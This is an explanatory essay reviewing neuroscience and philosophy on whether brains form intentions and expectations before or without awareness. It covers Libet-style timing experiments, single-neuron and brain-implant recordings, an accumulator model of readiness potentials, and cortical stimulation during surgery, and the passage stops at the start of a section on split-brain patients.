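# Whether intentions and expectations can arise in behaviour-generating networks without conscious access

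## What would it mean for a network to intend or expect something outside awareness?

Most people think of intentions and expectations as states of mind that a person can report, such as intending to post a letter or expecting the kettle to click off. Neuroscientists also use the two words for patterns of recorded brain activity, even when no one has reported an intention or expectation. A behaviour-generating network is a set of neurons or artificial units whose activity selects, starts and steers an action. Such a network may hold a goal until the animal reaches it, or predict an event and adjust the action when the event does not occur. Whether it can do so without any subject being aware of the goal or prediction depends partly on evidence and partly on what "intend", "expect" and "aware" mean.

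When a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes hard, the driver behind can have her foot on the brake pedal before she notices why. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) reviews two experiments on this situation. In the first, 18 people drove in a simulator, 20 metres behind a computer-controlled car, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The flash of the brake lights set off a visual response, then a wave that the researchers link to judging the flash important, and a readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage that accompanies preparation for movement. Using these signals and recordings from the leg muscles, a computer could detect emergency braking early enough to save about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres of road. The second experiment, with 20 people driving a real car on a closed track,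 produced similar results.

A passenger who feels the car slow down will think that the driver meant to avoid a crash. This is an inferred state, which an observer ascribes from behaviour. The EEG provides a measured state of the network. An accessible state is one the driver herself can report or reason about, and it need not match either of the others. Blankertz and colleagues write that brain recordings can pick up states before they reach consciousness, but the braking experiments, as they describe them, did not measure when the drivers became aware of the lights. The 130 milliseconds are the interval between the EEG signal and the pedal press, so they don't show whether the signal preceded awareness. Libet (1999) held that awareness takes time to build up and that all quick responses therefore begin unconsciously. This would imply that the braking did too, but the theory is contested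 and nobody tested it on these drivers.

Harms, van Dijken and colleagues (2019), in *Walking Without Awareness*, put a signboard more than a metre high on a pavement in Utrecht and interviewed 234 pedestrians who had just passed it. None had bumped into it, yet 53.8% could neither recall it nor recognise it when they turned round to look. We can infer that these pedestrians meant to avoid the sign, and they could not report having seen it, but the study did not measure brain activity. Jin, Agdali and colleagues (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action*, also measured brain activity. Their participants played a sliding-block puzzle while trying to remember a film that ran behind it. Now and then the board vanished for 2 to 8 seconds, after which the players had to pick out their last move from four options and rate their confidence. The researchers counted a move as "aware" if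 the player was confident and right, and as "unaware" if the player was unsure and wrong. A negative voltage built up from about 600 milliseconds before both kinds of move, and its size did not differ significantly between them. A positive wave in the last 100 milliseconds was larger before aware moves. So only part of the preparation looked alike with and without awareness.

### What intentions and expectations do

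Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, point out that researchers who study how animals read each other's goals seldom define their terms. One definition they quote makes intention the "mental process of steering and controlling actions until the intended goal is achieved". This is a little circular, and the word "mental" assumes something we want to find out. It is safer to define an intention by what it does. Elisabeth Pacherie (2006), in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, gathers seven functions from earlier writers. Before an action, an intention ends deliberation, prompts planning about means, and coordinates the plan with other plans. Once the action is due, the intention initiates it, sustains it until completion, guides it and monitors its progress. Researchers can look for the last four functions in a nervous system without relying on self-report.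 An intention, then, is a state that selects an action or goal and keeps behaviour directed at it, and the word alone does not imply awareness.

An expectation is a state that predicts an event and changes behaviour or learning when the event does not come. The difference between the prediction and what happened is the prediction error. *Modulation of Motor Awareness*, a magnetic brain stimulation study, describes a proposal by Blakemore and colleagues that while a command goes to the muscles, the brain uses a copy of it to predict what the movement will feel like, then compares the prediction with the actual feedback. The part that makes the prediction is called a forward model. Pacherie gives an example of how little it may share with the person's beliefs. When you move your eyes normally, the image slides across the retina but the world seems to stay still, because the forward model has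 predicted the slide. If you press gently on your eyelid with a finger, the world seems to move even though you know that only the eye moved, because the forward model has no access to that knowledge.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence about which state produced it. Canteloup and Meunier had an experimenter move a raisin back and forth in front of 15 macaques. She either teased them with it at an open feeding hole ("unwilling") or knocked against a shutter that blocked the hole ("unable"). The monkeys spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when she was unwilling and 14% when she was unable, and the researchers concluded that macaques understand goal-directed actions. But the shutter also blocked the monkeys' own way to the raisin, which might explain much of the difference even if they didn't understand the experimenter's goal. The shutter less easily explains why they also threatened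 the unwilling experimenter more, although threats took up less than 0.5% of the time.

### Pacherie's three kinds of intention

Pacherie sorts intentions by their content and by how fast they work. If you decide to go to the hairdresser next week, you form a future-directed intention, which describes a type of action and leaves most of the details open. When the day comes, you form present-directed intentions, which tie the plan to your surroundings, such as a particular bus, stop or door. Motor intentions specify the movements themselves, such as your grip on a cup, which depends on whether you want to drink from it or turn it upside down. In *The phenomenology of action* (2008), Pacherie renamed the first two kinds "distal" and "proximal" because the older names suggest that they differ only in timing and that a long-range plan stops playing a role once the action starts.

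Philosophers usually link future-directed and present-directed intentions to awareness. A person's future-directed intention has to fit with her beliefs and other plans, so it has to be available for reasoning, but she need not be thinking about it. She still intends to go to the hairdresser while she is asleep, for example. On Pacherie's 2006 account, present-directed intentions control an action at the pace of conscious perception and rational thought. Motor intentions work faster, and we have only limited access to their contents.

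In an experiment by Pisella, Rossetti and colleagues, which Pacherie discusses, participants pointed at a green target. They were to follow it if it jumped and stop if it changed colour. When it did both at once, their hands still went to the new position during a window of roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds. Pacherie interprets this as a motor intention running on its own dynamics, partly outside the control of the present-directed intention. A motor intention can also start an action on its own. A heavy smoker absorbed in an argument may take out a cigarette and light it without noticing, and only then decide whether to carry on.

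Not everyone accepts that these motor states are intentions. *Motor Intentions* (Brozzo, 2017) argues that some of them breach constraints that intentions should meet, including conscious accessibility and consistency with the person's other attitudes. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) grants that we have only partial access to motor intentions, but replies that the higher levels keep them consistent indirectly, by constraining which ones form and catching discrepancies as the action unfolds. *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2014) resists treating motor representation as merely a variety of intention. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (Liljenström, 2021) allows intentions to be unconscious or conscious to various degrees, whereas decisions typically involve awareness. Motor intentions qualify as intentions under the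 functional definition, and much of the dispute is about how to use the word, though some philosophers go further and deny that inaccessible states are mental at all.

These motor intentions are modest, however. The people in the pointing experiment had understood an instruction and agreed to follow it, and they failed to control only one fast correction while pursuing a goal they could have stated. A motor intention outside awareness is therefore poor evidence that someone can have a plan without being aware of it.

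### Access, experience and report

"Aware" also needs defining. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) argued that the word "consciousness" covers several different things, two of which he separated. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste coffee. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech, a definition Stoljar quotes in full in *In Praise of Poise*. "Poised" means roughly that the person is disposed to use the content, whether or not she is using it now. "Rational" excludes cases like the pointing experiment, where the target's position controlled the hand even when the person's own instructions called for a halt.

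The usual evidence for both kinds of consciousness is report, meaning any response, spoken or trained, by which a subject indicates what it is aware of. Report is natural evidence for access, because control of speech is part of the definition of access. For experience, we rely on report mainly because we have little else to go on. Block describes the problem this creates in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007). A module is a specialised system largely closed off from the rest of the mind. If a person has no access to a representation inside a module, and so cannot report it, how could we tell whether it is phenomenally conscious? Block suggests finding the neural basis of experience in clear cases, where people are confident and we have no reason to doubt them, and then looking for the same thing inside the module. But the machinery that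 produces the reports is also active in the clear cases, so we would have to separate it from the basis of the experience.

A missing report is therefore much stronger evidence of "no access" than of "no experience". It can mislead even about access, because a person may have been aware of something and forgotten it. Jin and colleagues found fewer aware moves the longer the quiz was delayed, as forgetting would predict, so they compared short and long delays in the brain data.

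### Four tests

We need more than activity that comes before a movement to say that a network holds an intention or an expectation. Four tests provide most of what we need.

1. The state persists without the stimulus. A reflex ends soon after its trigger, while a goal has to outlast it. Heath, Maraj and colleagues (2008), in *Action Without Awareness*, report from their earlier work that people scale a reach to the size of a target without needing to be aware of that size, and that such action without awareness can persist after a delay of two seconds.

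2. The state predicts behaviour. Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, detected emergency braking about 600 milliseconds before it began, with 91% accuracy in ten people. Prediction alone is cheap, though. A decoder may succeed because it picks up the brain's response to the emergency and not any intention to brake, and Blankertz and colleagues warn that a driver can still cancel a movement after the preparatory signal appears.

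3. Changing the state changes behaviour. This calls for an intervention. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* cites Haggard and Magno, who applied a magnetic pulse over the left motor cortex. The pulse delayed movements of the right hand considerably and had little effect on when people thought they had moved.

4. The state ends or changes when the goal is met or the prediction fails. People who point at a target that shifts in mid-reach will correct the movement without noticing the shift. Pacherie takes such experiments to show that they are unaware of the correction as well. But *Action Evaluation Is Modulated Dominantly by Internal Sensorimotor Information* describes work by Johnson and Haggard in which participants could reproduce the details of their correction whether or not they had noticed the target move. "Unaware" always needs an object: unaware of what?

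A thermostat does quite well on these four tests. Its setting persists, predicts when the heating comes on, changes the heating when someone turns the dial, and stops driving the boiler once the room is warm. The tests identify states by their function, so a network can pass all four with or without awareness.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The weakest claim is that a state can precede awareness. Libet and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act before there is any "(at least recallable)" awareness of having decided. The qualifier in brackets allows for the possibility that people were aware of deciding earlier but could not recall it. Even if the conclusion is right, it shows only a delay, and every intention might still reach awareness eventually.

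A stronger claim is that a state can affect behaviour and end without the person ever becoming aware of it. The Utrecht pedestrians and the puzzle players are evidence for this, but the main rival explanation is that they were aware of the state and then forgot it. In *Failure to see money on a tree*, Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014) tried to avoid this problem by observing people's reactions instead of relying on their memory. They clipped dollar bills to a branch that hung at head height over a path and watched 396 people go by. Only 12 walked into the branch, while about 20% of those not using a phone and 6% of those using one stopped to look at the money or take it. Failing to stop doesn't prove that someone missed the money, however, since a person in a hurry can notice three dollars and keep walking.

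The strongest claim is that intentions and expectations can occur in a creature with no awareness at all. None of the evidence so far tests this, because the walkers, drivers and players were awake and aware of a great deal. The players had a day of training and knew the aim of the game, and Harms and colleagues attribute the pedestrians' success to highly automated, skilled behaviour. A network in a conscious person may take over a goal that the person once chose knowingly, or run a routine that took attention to learn. In such cases we cannot tell whether the network would have acquired the goal or routine if the person had not been conscious. To support the strongest claim, we would need a creature that passes the four tests and that we have independent grounds for thinking unaware. The lack of a report is not evidence of unawareness if the creature cannot report.

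## Do brains form intentions before their owners are aware of them?

To answer this, researchers have to find an intention in the brain and compare when it forms with when the person becomes aware of it. Recordings from monkeys helped with the first step. Neuroscientists had known since the 1970s that cells in the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain between the visual and motor areas, fire while a monkey waits to move towards a target. The firing could mean that the monkey was planning the movement or that it was paying attention to the place where the target had been.

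In *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex*, Snyder, Batista and Andersen (1997) kept the target in the same place and changed the movement. A flash of light marked the target, and its colour indicated whether the monkey should look or reach there. After the light went out, the monkey had to wait before moving. Most of the cells fired differently depending on the planned movement, whereas cells that encoded only attention should have fired about equally, because the monkey had to remember the same spot either way. Some cells fired before both movements, but a monkey that is about to reach for something may also plan to look at it, even if it never does. The researchers therefore had the monkeys plan a look and a reach in opposite directions at the same time, and the activity of many of these cells reflected only one of the two plans.

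Monkeys can also drop a plan before it shows in their movements. Peixoto and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, had macaques judge which way a cloud of dots was drifting and answer by reaching to one of two targets. A computer used recordings from electrodes in the motor and premotor cortex to continuously estimate which target the monkey favoured. Sometimes the estimate swung from one target to the other while the monkey's arm was still. When the computer stopped the dots at chosen moments and made the monkey answer, the latest estimate predicted the answer much better than the dots alone did. The swings were also more common when the dots were hard to read and tended to go from the wrong answer to the right one, as would be expected if they were changes of mind.

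In both experiments, the network held a state that selected an action before an observer could have inferred the choice from behaviour. But neither experiment measured awareness, and a monkey that changes its mind about the dots may know that it has. To compare such states with awareness, researchers studied people, who can say when they felt an urge to move.

### Libet's clock

In an experiment Libet and colleagues published in 1983, people watched a spot circle a clock face about once every two and a half seconds. They moved a hand whenever they felt like it, then said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge (the urge time, or W). Meanwhile, the researchers recorded the readiness potential from the scalp. According to *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action*, this preparatory activity began more than 350 milliseconds before people became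 aware of deciding to act.

People can time outside events quite well with such a clock. Libet found that they placed a touch on the skin to within about 50 milliseconds on average. An urge is harder to time, because no one else can check when it happened and participants have to decide what counts as an urge. They also report it after they have moved, so the movement may affect their answer. The start of the readiness potential is hard to locate too, because the potential is clear only in an average over many movements. The researchers also averaged only the stretches of recording that ended in a movement. Finally, everyone in the experiment had agreed to move their hand at some point, so they consciously intended to move well before W.

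If the readiness potential causes the urge to move, it should start earlier when the urge comes earlier. Haggard and Eimer tested this with people who chose freely between their left and right index fingers. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that the readiness potential instead tended to start later on trials with an early urge. Haggard and Eimer also measured the lateralised readiness potential, a difference in voltage between the two sides of the brain that appears once the brain is preparing to move one particular hand. This signal started earlier when the urge came earlier, so it may contribute to the urge, although something else could cause both.

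Brain scans have found much longer gaps. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* describes how Soon and colleagues could classify people's choices from brain activity up to a few seconds before the choice entered awareness. But, as with the braking drivers, predicting a choice from brain activity does not show that the brain has already settled it.

### Single neurons before the urge

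In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from individual neurons, whereas a scalp electrode picks up the summed activity of a great many. Their 12 participants had severe epilepsy, and surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. With the electrodes in place, the patients did Libet's task on a laptop. On average, they reported feeling the urge to press the key 193 milliseconds before they pressed it.

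Fried and colleagues recorded 760 units (single neurons, or small groups that the electrode could not separate) in the medial frontal lobe. This area includes the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. In the last 400 milliseconds before W, 128 of the units (17%) fired at a different rate from their baseline, measured between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before W. Only 8% of units in the temporal lobe did so. Of the 128 frontal units, 55 sped up and 73 slowed down.

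They then trained a classifier to distinguish activity before W from baseline activity. With 512 frontal units, it was right nearly 90% of the time half a second before W and over 70% of the time a full second before. These units came from different patients and sessions, but the classifier treated them as if they belonged to one brain. A more realistic figure is the 73% accuracy at half a second with 37 neurons recorded together in a single session. They also used the pooled activity to estimate W itself. The estimates were 152 milliseconds too early on average, with a wide spread (a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds).

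To test whether the patients had reported W too late, Fried and colleagues moved W earlier or later in the data and added random errors to it. Errors of up to about 200 milliseconds made little difference to the number of responding neurons, but errors of several hundred milliseconds did not fit the data. Misreading the clock is therefore a poor explanation for neurons that change their firing 700 milliseconds or more before W.

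A bigger problem with calling this activity an intention is that every trial ended in a key press and the baseline came from the same trials, so the classifier was never tested on activity that rose without leading to a press. Fried and colleagues suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined firing of these neurons crosses a threshold, though they grant that the causal link remains unclear. *Neurons as will and representation*, a later review, also attributes the experience of voluntary action to activity that builds up beforehand in frontal and parietal areas. If a threshold is what matters, we need to know whether the brain has decided anything before the activity reaches it.

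### How noise can look like an early decision

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that the brain may not have. Their model is a leaky accumulator, a quantity that builds up from its inputs and drains away over time:

dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

Here x is the level of activity and I is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the task requires a movement sooner or later. The leak, k, pulls x back down, more strongly as x gets higher. The last term is random noise of size c. (The W in dW is the standard symbol for a random walk, not the urge time.) The movement starts when x reaches a threshold.

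Schurger and colleagues simulated this in one-millisecond steps. They set c to 0.1 and chose the other values to match how long real people waited before moving, which gave I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, activity starts at zero and climbs to 0.14 after two seconds and 0.21 after six. It then levels off at I/k = 0.22, where the push and the leak cancel out, so it never reaches the threshold and the person never moves.

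The noise shifts x up or down by about 0.003 each millisecond. Because the leak is slow, these shifts partly persist for a couple of seconds, and x wanders around 0.22 with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above 0.22, so before long a run of upward shifts will carry x across it. The person then moves, at a moment that nothing in the system had set in advance.

Suppose a researcher lined up many such movements and averaged the activity that came before them. Once x has settled around 0.22, its average value s seconds before it reaches the threshold is roughly 0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5s). This gives 0.237 three seconds before, 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before, and 0.298 at the threshold. The formula ignores the condition that x must not have crossed the threshold earlier, which would make the curve lower, and steeper near the end. The average rises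 smoothly for several seconds, much like the readiness potential when negative voltage is plotted upward.

The average of 0.249 two seconds before the movement does not show that the decision was already under way. If we take a system at 0.249 and run it forwards, its activity will fall, on average, to about 0.237 a second later. The average climbs before the movement only because the researcher has picked out stretches of activity that ended at the threshold. Share prices would show the same effect. If you took hundreds of prices that wander without any trend and lined them up on the day each first hit £100, their average over the previous month would rise to £100.

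Schurger and colleagues tested the model in two ways. They used the values they had fitted to the waiting times to predict the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the button press, and the fit was very close (r² = 0.96). They also added clicks to Libet's task at unpredictable times, and people had to press the button as soon as they heard one. If activity wanders all the time, it will sometimes be near the threshold when a click comes, and the response should be fast. In 13 people, the voltage before the click was more negative ahead of the fastest third of responses than ahead of the slowest third. People could not have been preparing for the click, because they did not know when it would come. The fast responses also did not come later in the trial, when people might have been readier to move in general.

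On this account, the decision to move immediately occurs when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. Participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press, so the gap that Libet found between decision and awareness may not exist. Schurger and colleagues note that they have shown only that the readiness potential could reflect such fluctuations. The model may also help explain why a similar build-up occurs in crayfish before they walk.

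The random part of the model does not meet the definition of an intention, because a fluctuation two seconds before the movement does not select an action or keep behaviour directed at one. The steady input, I, is a better candidate, but people know about it because they have just agreed to the task. Schurger and colleagues compare this to reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee in reach. You mean to drink the coffee, and sooner or later you pick up the cup, but there may be no reason why you picked it up at that moment rather than half a second later.

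### The piano that played itself

N.S., a woman with a spinal injury, cannot control movement below her upper shoulders. Electrodes in her posterior parietal cortex and a decoder let her play a virtual piano by attempting to move her fingers. *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that she sometimes felt that "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". It seemed to her that the decoder knew the tune. A random fluctuation in brain activity might trigger a key too early, but it would not reliably select the correct next key.

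The researchers gave N.S. and E.S., a man with a similar injury, a version of Libet's task. Each trial began with a cue to either shrug a shoulder, which they could still do, or try to squeeze a hand, which they could not. They waited for at least one turn of the clock, moved or tried to when they felt the urge, and reported W. Activity in the parietal cortex rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before W. The rise had much the same shape on single trials as in the average, although individual neurons varied and some changed only around or after W.

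Aflalo and colleagues then asked whether these neurons were more closely tied to the urge or to the movement. They could separate the two because the interval between them varied from trial to trial. If a neuron always fires half a second before the muscles do, its activity will look sharp when we line up the trials by movement and blurred when we line them up by W. The activity of every group of neurons either lined up better with the movement or showed no difference, and the groups that showed no difference had weaker signals, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The comparison somewhat favours the movement, because electrodes on the muscle timed it, while the participants had to read W off a clock. To estimate how much error this adds, the researchers had both participants time beeps on the same clock. They concluded that the error could not easily explain the result, but they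 still regard the difference in method as a complication.

They also traced the activity back to the start of the trial. The patterns that rose before W first appeared when the cue showed participants which movement to make. The network had therefore held a plan for seconds, and the rise before W was the last stage in carrying it out. This suggested that the activity depended on an earlier decision to do the task at all.

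#### Opting out

Only N.S. did the experiment that tested this idea. On each trial, a beep sounded 1.5 seconds before the cue. She had to decide before the beep whether to take part, so she did not yet know which movement the cue would indicate. She failed to decide in time on only one of 286 trials, and she chose to perform 65.2% of the trials. The cue set off activity specific to the movement when she had chosen to take part, but when she had opted out, the same kind of cue produced either no such activity or activity that quickly died away.

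So the early activity depended on whether N.S. was going to do the task, and was not an automatic response to the cue. But the researchers found no sign in the recordings, before the cue, of whether she would take part. The claim that she had already chosen depends on her own report, and if she had secretly waited for the cue before deciding, the recordings might have looked the same. Aflalo and colleagues acknowledge this, and think that other areas, perhaps in the frontal cortex, encode such abstract choices.

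A defender of Libet could also argue that unconscious activity may have preceded N.S.'s choice to take part. The opt-out task cannot exclude this, because the researchers recorded from only one small brain region and did not time her awareness of that choice. The task does show that the decision need not start with the activity just before W.

#### Choosing the next movement

In another experiment, N.S. could shrug her shoulder or try to move her thumb or index finger, in any order and at any time. The researchers asked her to move as soon as she decided on a movement and to avoid repeating sequences. She named each movement as she made it. Half of the intervals between movements were longer than 1.9 seconds.

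Information about a movement rose sharply about a second before N.S. made it, but the neurons began to encode it at around the time she was making the previous movement. When the interval between movements was longer, encoding began at least 1.9 seconds ahead. N.S. may have had habits, such as usually following a shrug with a thumb movement, that would let a decoder guess the next movement from the current one. The researchers found the same pattern after removing the activity that they could attribute to the current movement.

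This is the closest any of these experiments comes to finding a specific plan its owner was unaware of. If N.S. followed the instructions, she had not yet decided on a movement 1.9 seconds before making it, although her neurons already carried information about which one it would be. But the researchers did not ask her to report urges in this task, because they wanted the movements to flow naturally. They presume she was unaware of the plan because, in Libet's task, the activity that precedes awareness occupies roughly the last second before a movement. N.S. may have known what she was going to do next, since she was trying not to repeat herself and so had a reason to think ahead.

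#### What the early activity is for

Aflalo and colleagues reject "preconscious" for this activity and prefer "implicit". They suggest "post- or peri-conscious" might be more accurate, since the activity follows from a decision the person has already made. In Pacherie's terms, the person has a conscious intention to do the task and the network supplies the motor intention. This view could also explain what happened with the piano. N.S. intended to play the tune, her parietal cortex encoded each note ahead of time, and the decoder played it before she felt she had moved.

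This partly agrees with Schurger and colleagues, who also say that the goal comes first and the network then produces a movement at some unspecified time. The two groups disagree about the final second. Aflalo and colleagues found activity with a consistent shape that rose well before the 150 milliseconds in the accumulator model and differed between a shrug and a squeeze. They infer that a distinct event leading to the movement occurs hundreds of milliseconds before awareness. In other words, noise may help determine when someone moves, but the activity before the urge contains more than noise.

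Neurons in the parietal cortex followed the movement more closely than the urge, yet damage to the area affects the urge. Patients with such damage can still start movements, but they report the urge at about the moment they move, whereas healthy people report it some 200 milliseconds earlier. Aflalo and colleagues propose that the neurons they recorded anticipate the movement and pass this information to other areas, which produce the experience of the urge. This would fit the finding that stimulating parts of the parietal cortex can make people feel an urge to move.

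### Does motor cortex fire when we feel the intention?

Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, recorded further along the path to movement, in the last stage of the cortex before commands go to the spinal cord. Their participant, a 27-year-old man whose hands are paralysed, had 96 electrodes in his primary motor cortex. When a computer detected that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles and the hand closed around a ball. Because the computer controlled this stimulation, the researchers could separate his intentions from his hand's movements. In some blocks of trials he intended to move and nothing happened, and in others the computer closed his hand when he had not intended it.

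In the blocks where his intention produced no movement, the average firing in his motor cortex began to rise 14 milliseconds after the time he gave for first intending to move. Noel and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 120 milliseconds either way. By contrast, the medial frontal neurons that Fried and colleagues recorded changed their firing 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the urge, according to Noel and colleagues. Perhaps, then, people feel an intention when it reaches the motor cortex.

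However, the match disappears when we look beyond average firing. The decoder, which combined signals from all the electrodes, began to separate intended from unintended movements 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved. The man placed his intention about 600 milliseconds before the movement, so the same patch of cortex contained information about his intention roughly half a second before the time he reported for it. Noel and colleagues accept that the two measures differ, and speculate that the experience of intention may come when activity shifts from a pattern that cannot move the body to one that can.

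Their results also give us reason to doubt times reported using the clock. The man reported his hand movements as occurring about 455 milliseconds before they did, perhaps because of his injury or his years of using the device. When the researchers blocked the movement, he reported his intention about 200 milliseconds earlier than when they let it happen. The blocking came after the intention, so the reported time depended partly on what followed, or on what he had learned to expect in that block of trials. If W can shift by 200 milliseconds, a match to within 120 milliseconds is weak evidence. These results come from one man, so we don't know whether other people's reports would shift as much.

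### When the same neurons respond to other people's actions

So far we have assumed that neurons that encode an action before a person performs it encode her intention to perform it. *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions* (Bougou, Gamez and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about this assumption. Two paralysed participants had electrodes in the motor cortex and the superior parietal lobule, the upper part of the parietal cortex. They either intended to lift, slide or rotate something with one hand or watched someone else's hand do it.

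In the motor cortex, 45% of the units responded when the participants intended an action and only 11% when they watched one. In the parietal cortex, the figures were 46% and 26%. Of the units that responded in either situation, 35% in the parietal cortex and 12% in the motor cortex responded in both. Many of the parietal units also encoded the same type of action in the same way whether the participant intended it or saw it. A decoder that detects "lift" in the parietal cortex may therefore be detecting either an intention to lift or the sight of someone else lifting.

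Bougou and colleagues also told participants to intend one action while watching a different one. The parietal cortex encoded the watched action only when it mattered for the task, while the motor cortex still mainly reflected the intended action. This suggests that the parietal neurons link what a person sees to what she is trying to do, and that we need to know the context, or record from the motor cortex as well, before we call parietal activity an intention.

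This is not much of a problem for Aflalo and colleagues' version of Libet's task, in which the participants watched a clock, not a hand, and then made the movement that the neurons encoded. It matters more for the free-choice task. If parietal neurons can encode an action that a person merely sees, perhaps they can also encode one that she is merely considering. N.S. might have been considering a thumb movement as one option without having chosen it, although Bougou and colleagues did not test this.

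### Before awareness or without it?

To show that a state comes before awareness, a researcher has to measure the state and W on the same trials and find a gap larger than the likely error in W. The frontal lobe changes that Fried and colleagues found and the parietal cortex changes that Aflalo and colleagues found meet this standard reasonably well. Noel and colleagues' decoder does too, but with a less trustworthy W. The readiness potential does not meet the standard as long as fluctuations might explain it.

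N.S. and E.S. knew whether they were going to shrug or squeeze, because the cue had told them, and most of Fried and colleagues' patients had no choice of which finger to press with. They knew what they intended to do and that they would do it soon, so the early activity preceded only their awareness of starting the movement. Fried and colleagues also let three patients choose between their left and right hands, and could predict the choice from 83 units with accuracy well above chance. This comes closer to an intention with its own content, but the patients might have picked a hand well before they felt the urge to press.

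None of these tasks could show an intention that never reaches awareness, because a trial counts only if the person reports an urge. The piano case and the free-choice task don't require such a report, but neither included a measure of awareness at the time. When N.S. said that the keys hit themselves, she was still aware of the tune and of wanting to play it.

The researchers could make the free-choice task a real test by interrupting N.S. at random moments and asking which movement she was going to make next. If the decoder predicted correctly but she could only guess, then her brain would hold a specific plan that she could not access. But she would probably become aware of the plan a second or two later, when she carried it out, and she would have known all along that she was doing the task.

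## Do people report the intentions that moved them?

Interrupting N.S. to ask about her next movement would tell us something only if her answers were reliable. To check this, we need cases where we know, without asking the person, what caused an action or a feeling of intending one. Some of the clearest cases come from brain surgery.

### Stimulating the brain during surgery

Surgeons sometimes keep patients awake while removing a brain tumour, and apply small currents to the cortex to find areas they should not cut. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, studied seven such patients. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, three received stimulation to the parietal cortex and four to the premotor cortex, a frontal area that helps prepare movements.

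Stimulating the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move the hand, arm or foot on the opposite side of the body. Stimulating the left parietal cortex made them want to move their lips or talk. Discover quotes a 76-year-old man who, when a researcher asked whether he had moved, replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity. "My hand, my hand moved," said a 42-year-old man. Stimulating the premotor cortex made patients' mouths and limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved.

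Moving and believing that one has moved can therefore each occur without the other, a double dissociation. The evidence for a similar dissociation with intentions is less complete. The parietal patients felt an intention that no decision of theirs had produced. The premotor patients failed to report their movements, but they may have had no intentions to report, because the current caused the movements directly.

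Desmurget proposes that the imaginary movements occur because a strong current activates areas that simulate how an intended movement should unfold. If he is right, the patients were reporting a forward model's prediction as if it were an actual movement.

We don't know how natural these intentions felt. *Free will debates* objects that nobody tested whether patients could tell an intention produced by the electrode from one of their own. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one patient had a tumour near the stimulated site, which could have reorganised the cortex there. The same paper reports that half a second of magnetic pulses over a different part of the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement, but Desmurget and colleagues applied their current for four seconds.

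The effect also depends on the area. Liljenström describes earlier work in which Fried and colleagues stimulated the supplementary motor area. A weak current gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract. The urge was a good predictor of the movement that a stronger current would produce there.

#### Stopping a movement that the patient intends

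Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, began with an intention that the patients really had. Twelve patients rhythmically manipulated a handle with their right hand. Eight of them also kept saying "OK" while the hand was working normally and said "STOP" if they noticed a problem. The researchers then applied a current of 2 to 4.5 milliamps to either the premotor cortex or the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and the position of the body. Stimulating either area could stop the hand.

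Patients with somatosensory stimulation said "STOP" every time this happened. Those with premotor stimulation said "OK" on eight of nine trials while their hand was not moving. The remaining four patients, who also had premotor stimulation, answered just after the current ended, and on all four trials they said they had performed the task correctly. These numbers are small, and the researchers excluded some trials because the current had also disrupted speech.

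Fornia and colleagues think the premotor cortex helps compare the movement a person intends with the one that occurs. When the current disables this comparison, the patient still has the intention and reports the intended movement. They suggest that Desmurget's premotor patients didn't notice their own movements because they had intended nothing, which left nothing to compare the movements with. On this account, the patient who said "OK" was wrong about what the hand had done, though the report was still a fairly good guide to what the patient was trying to do.

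After brain damage, some people deny that they are paralysed, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. Fornia and colleagues mention that some of these patients open a bottle by holding it between their legs and using one hand. Their actions take account of the paralysis even while they insist that they can move the limb.

### A reason that the speaking hemisphere lacks

In the classic split-brain experiments, a patient acts for a reason known to the researchers but cannot say what it is. Surgeons had cut the patient's corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. When a patient looks straight ahead, a picture flashed on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually cannot speak.

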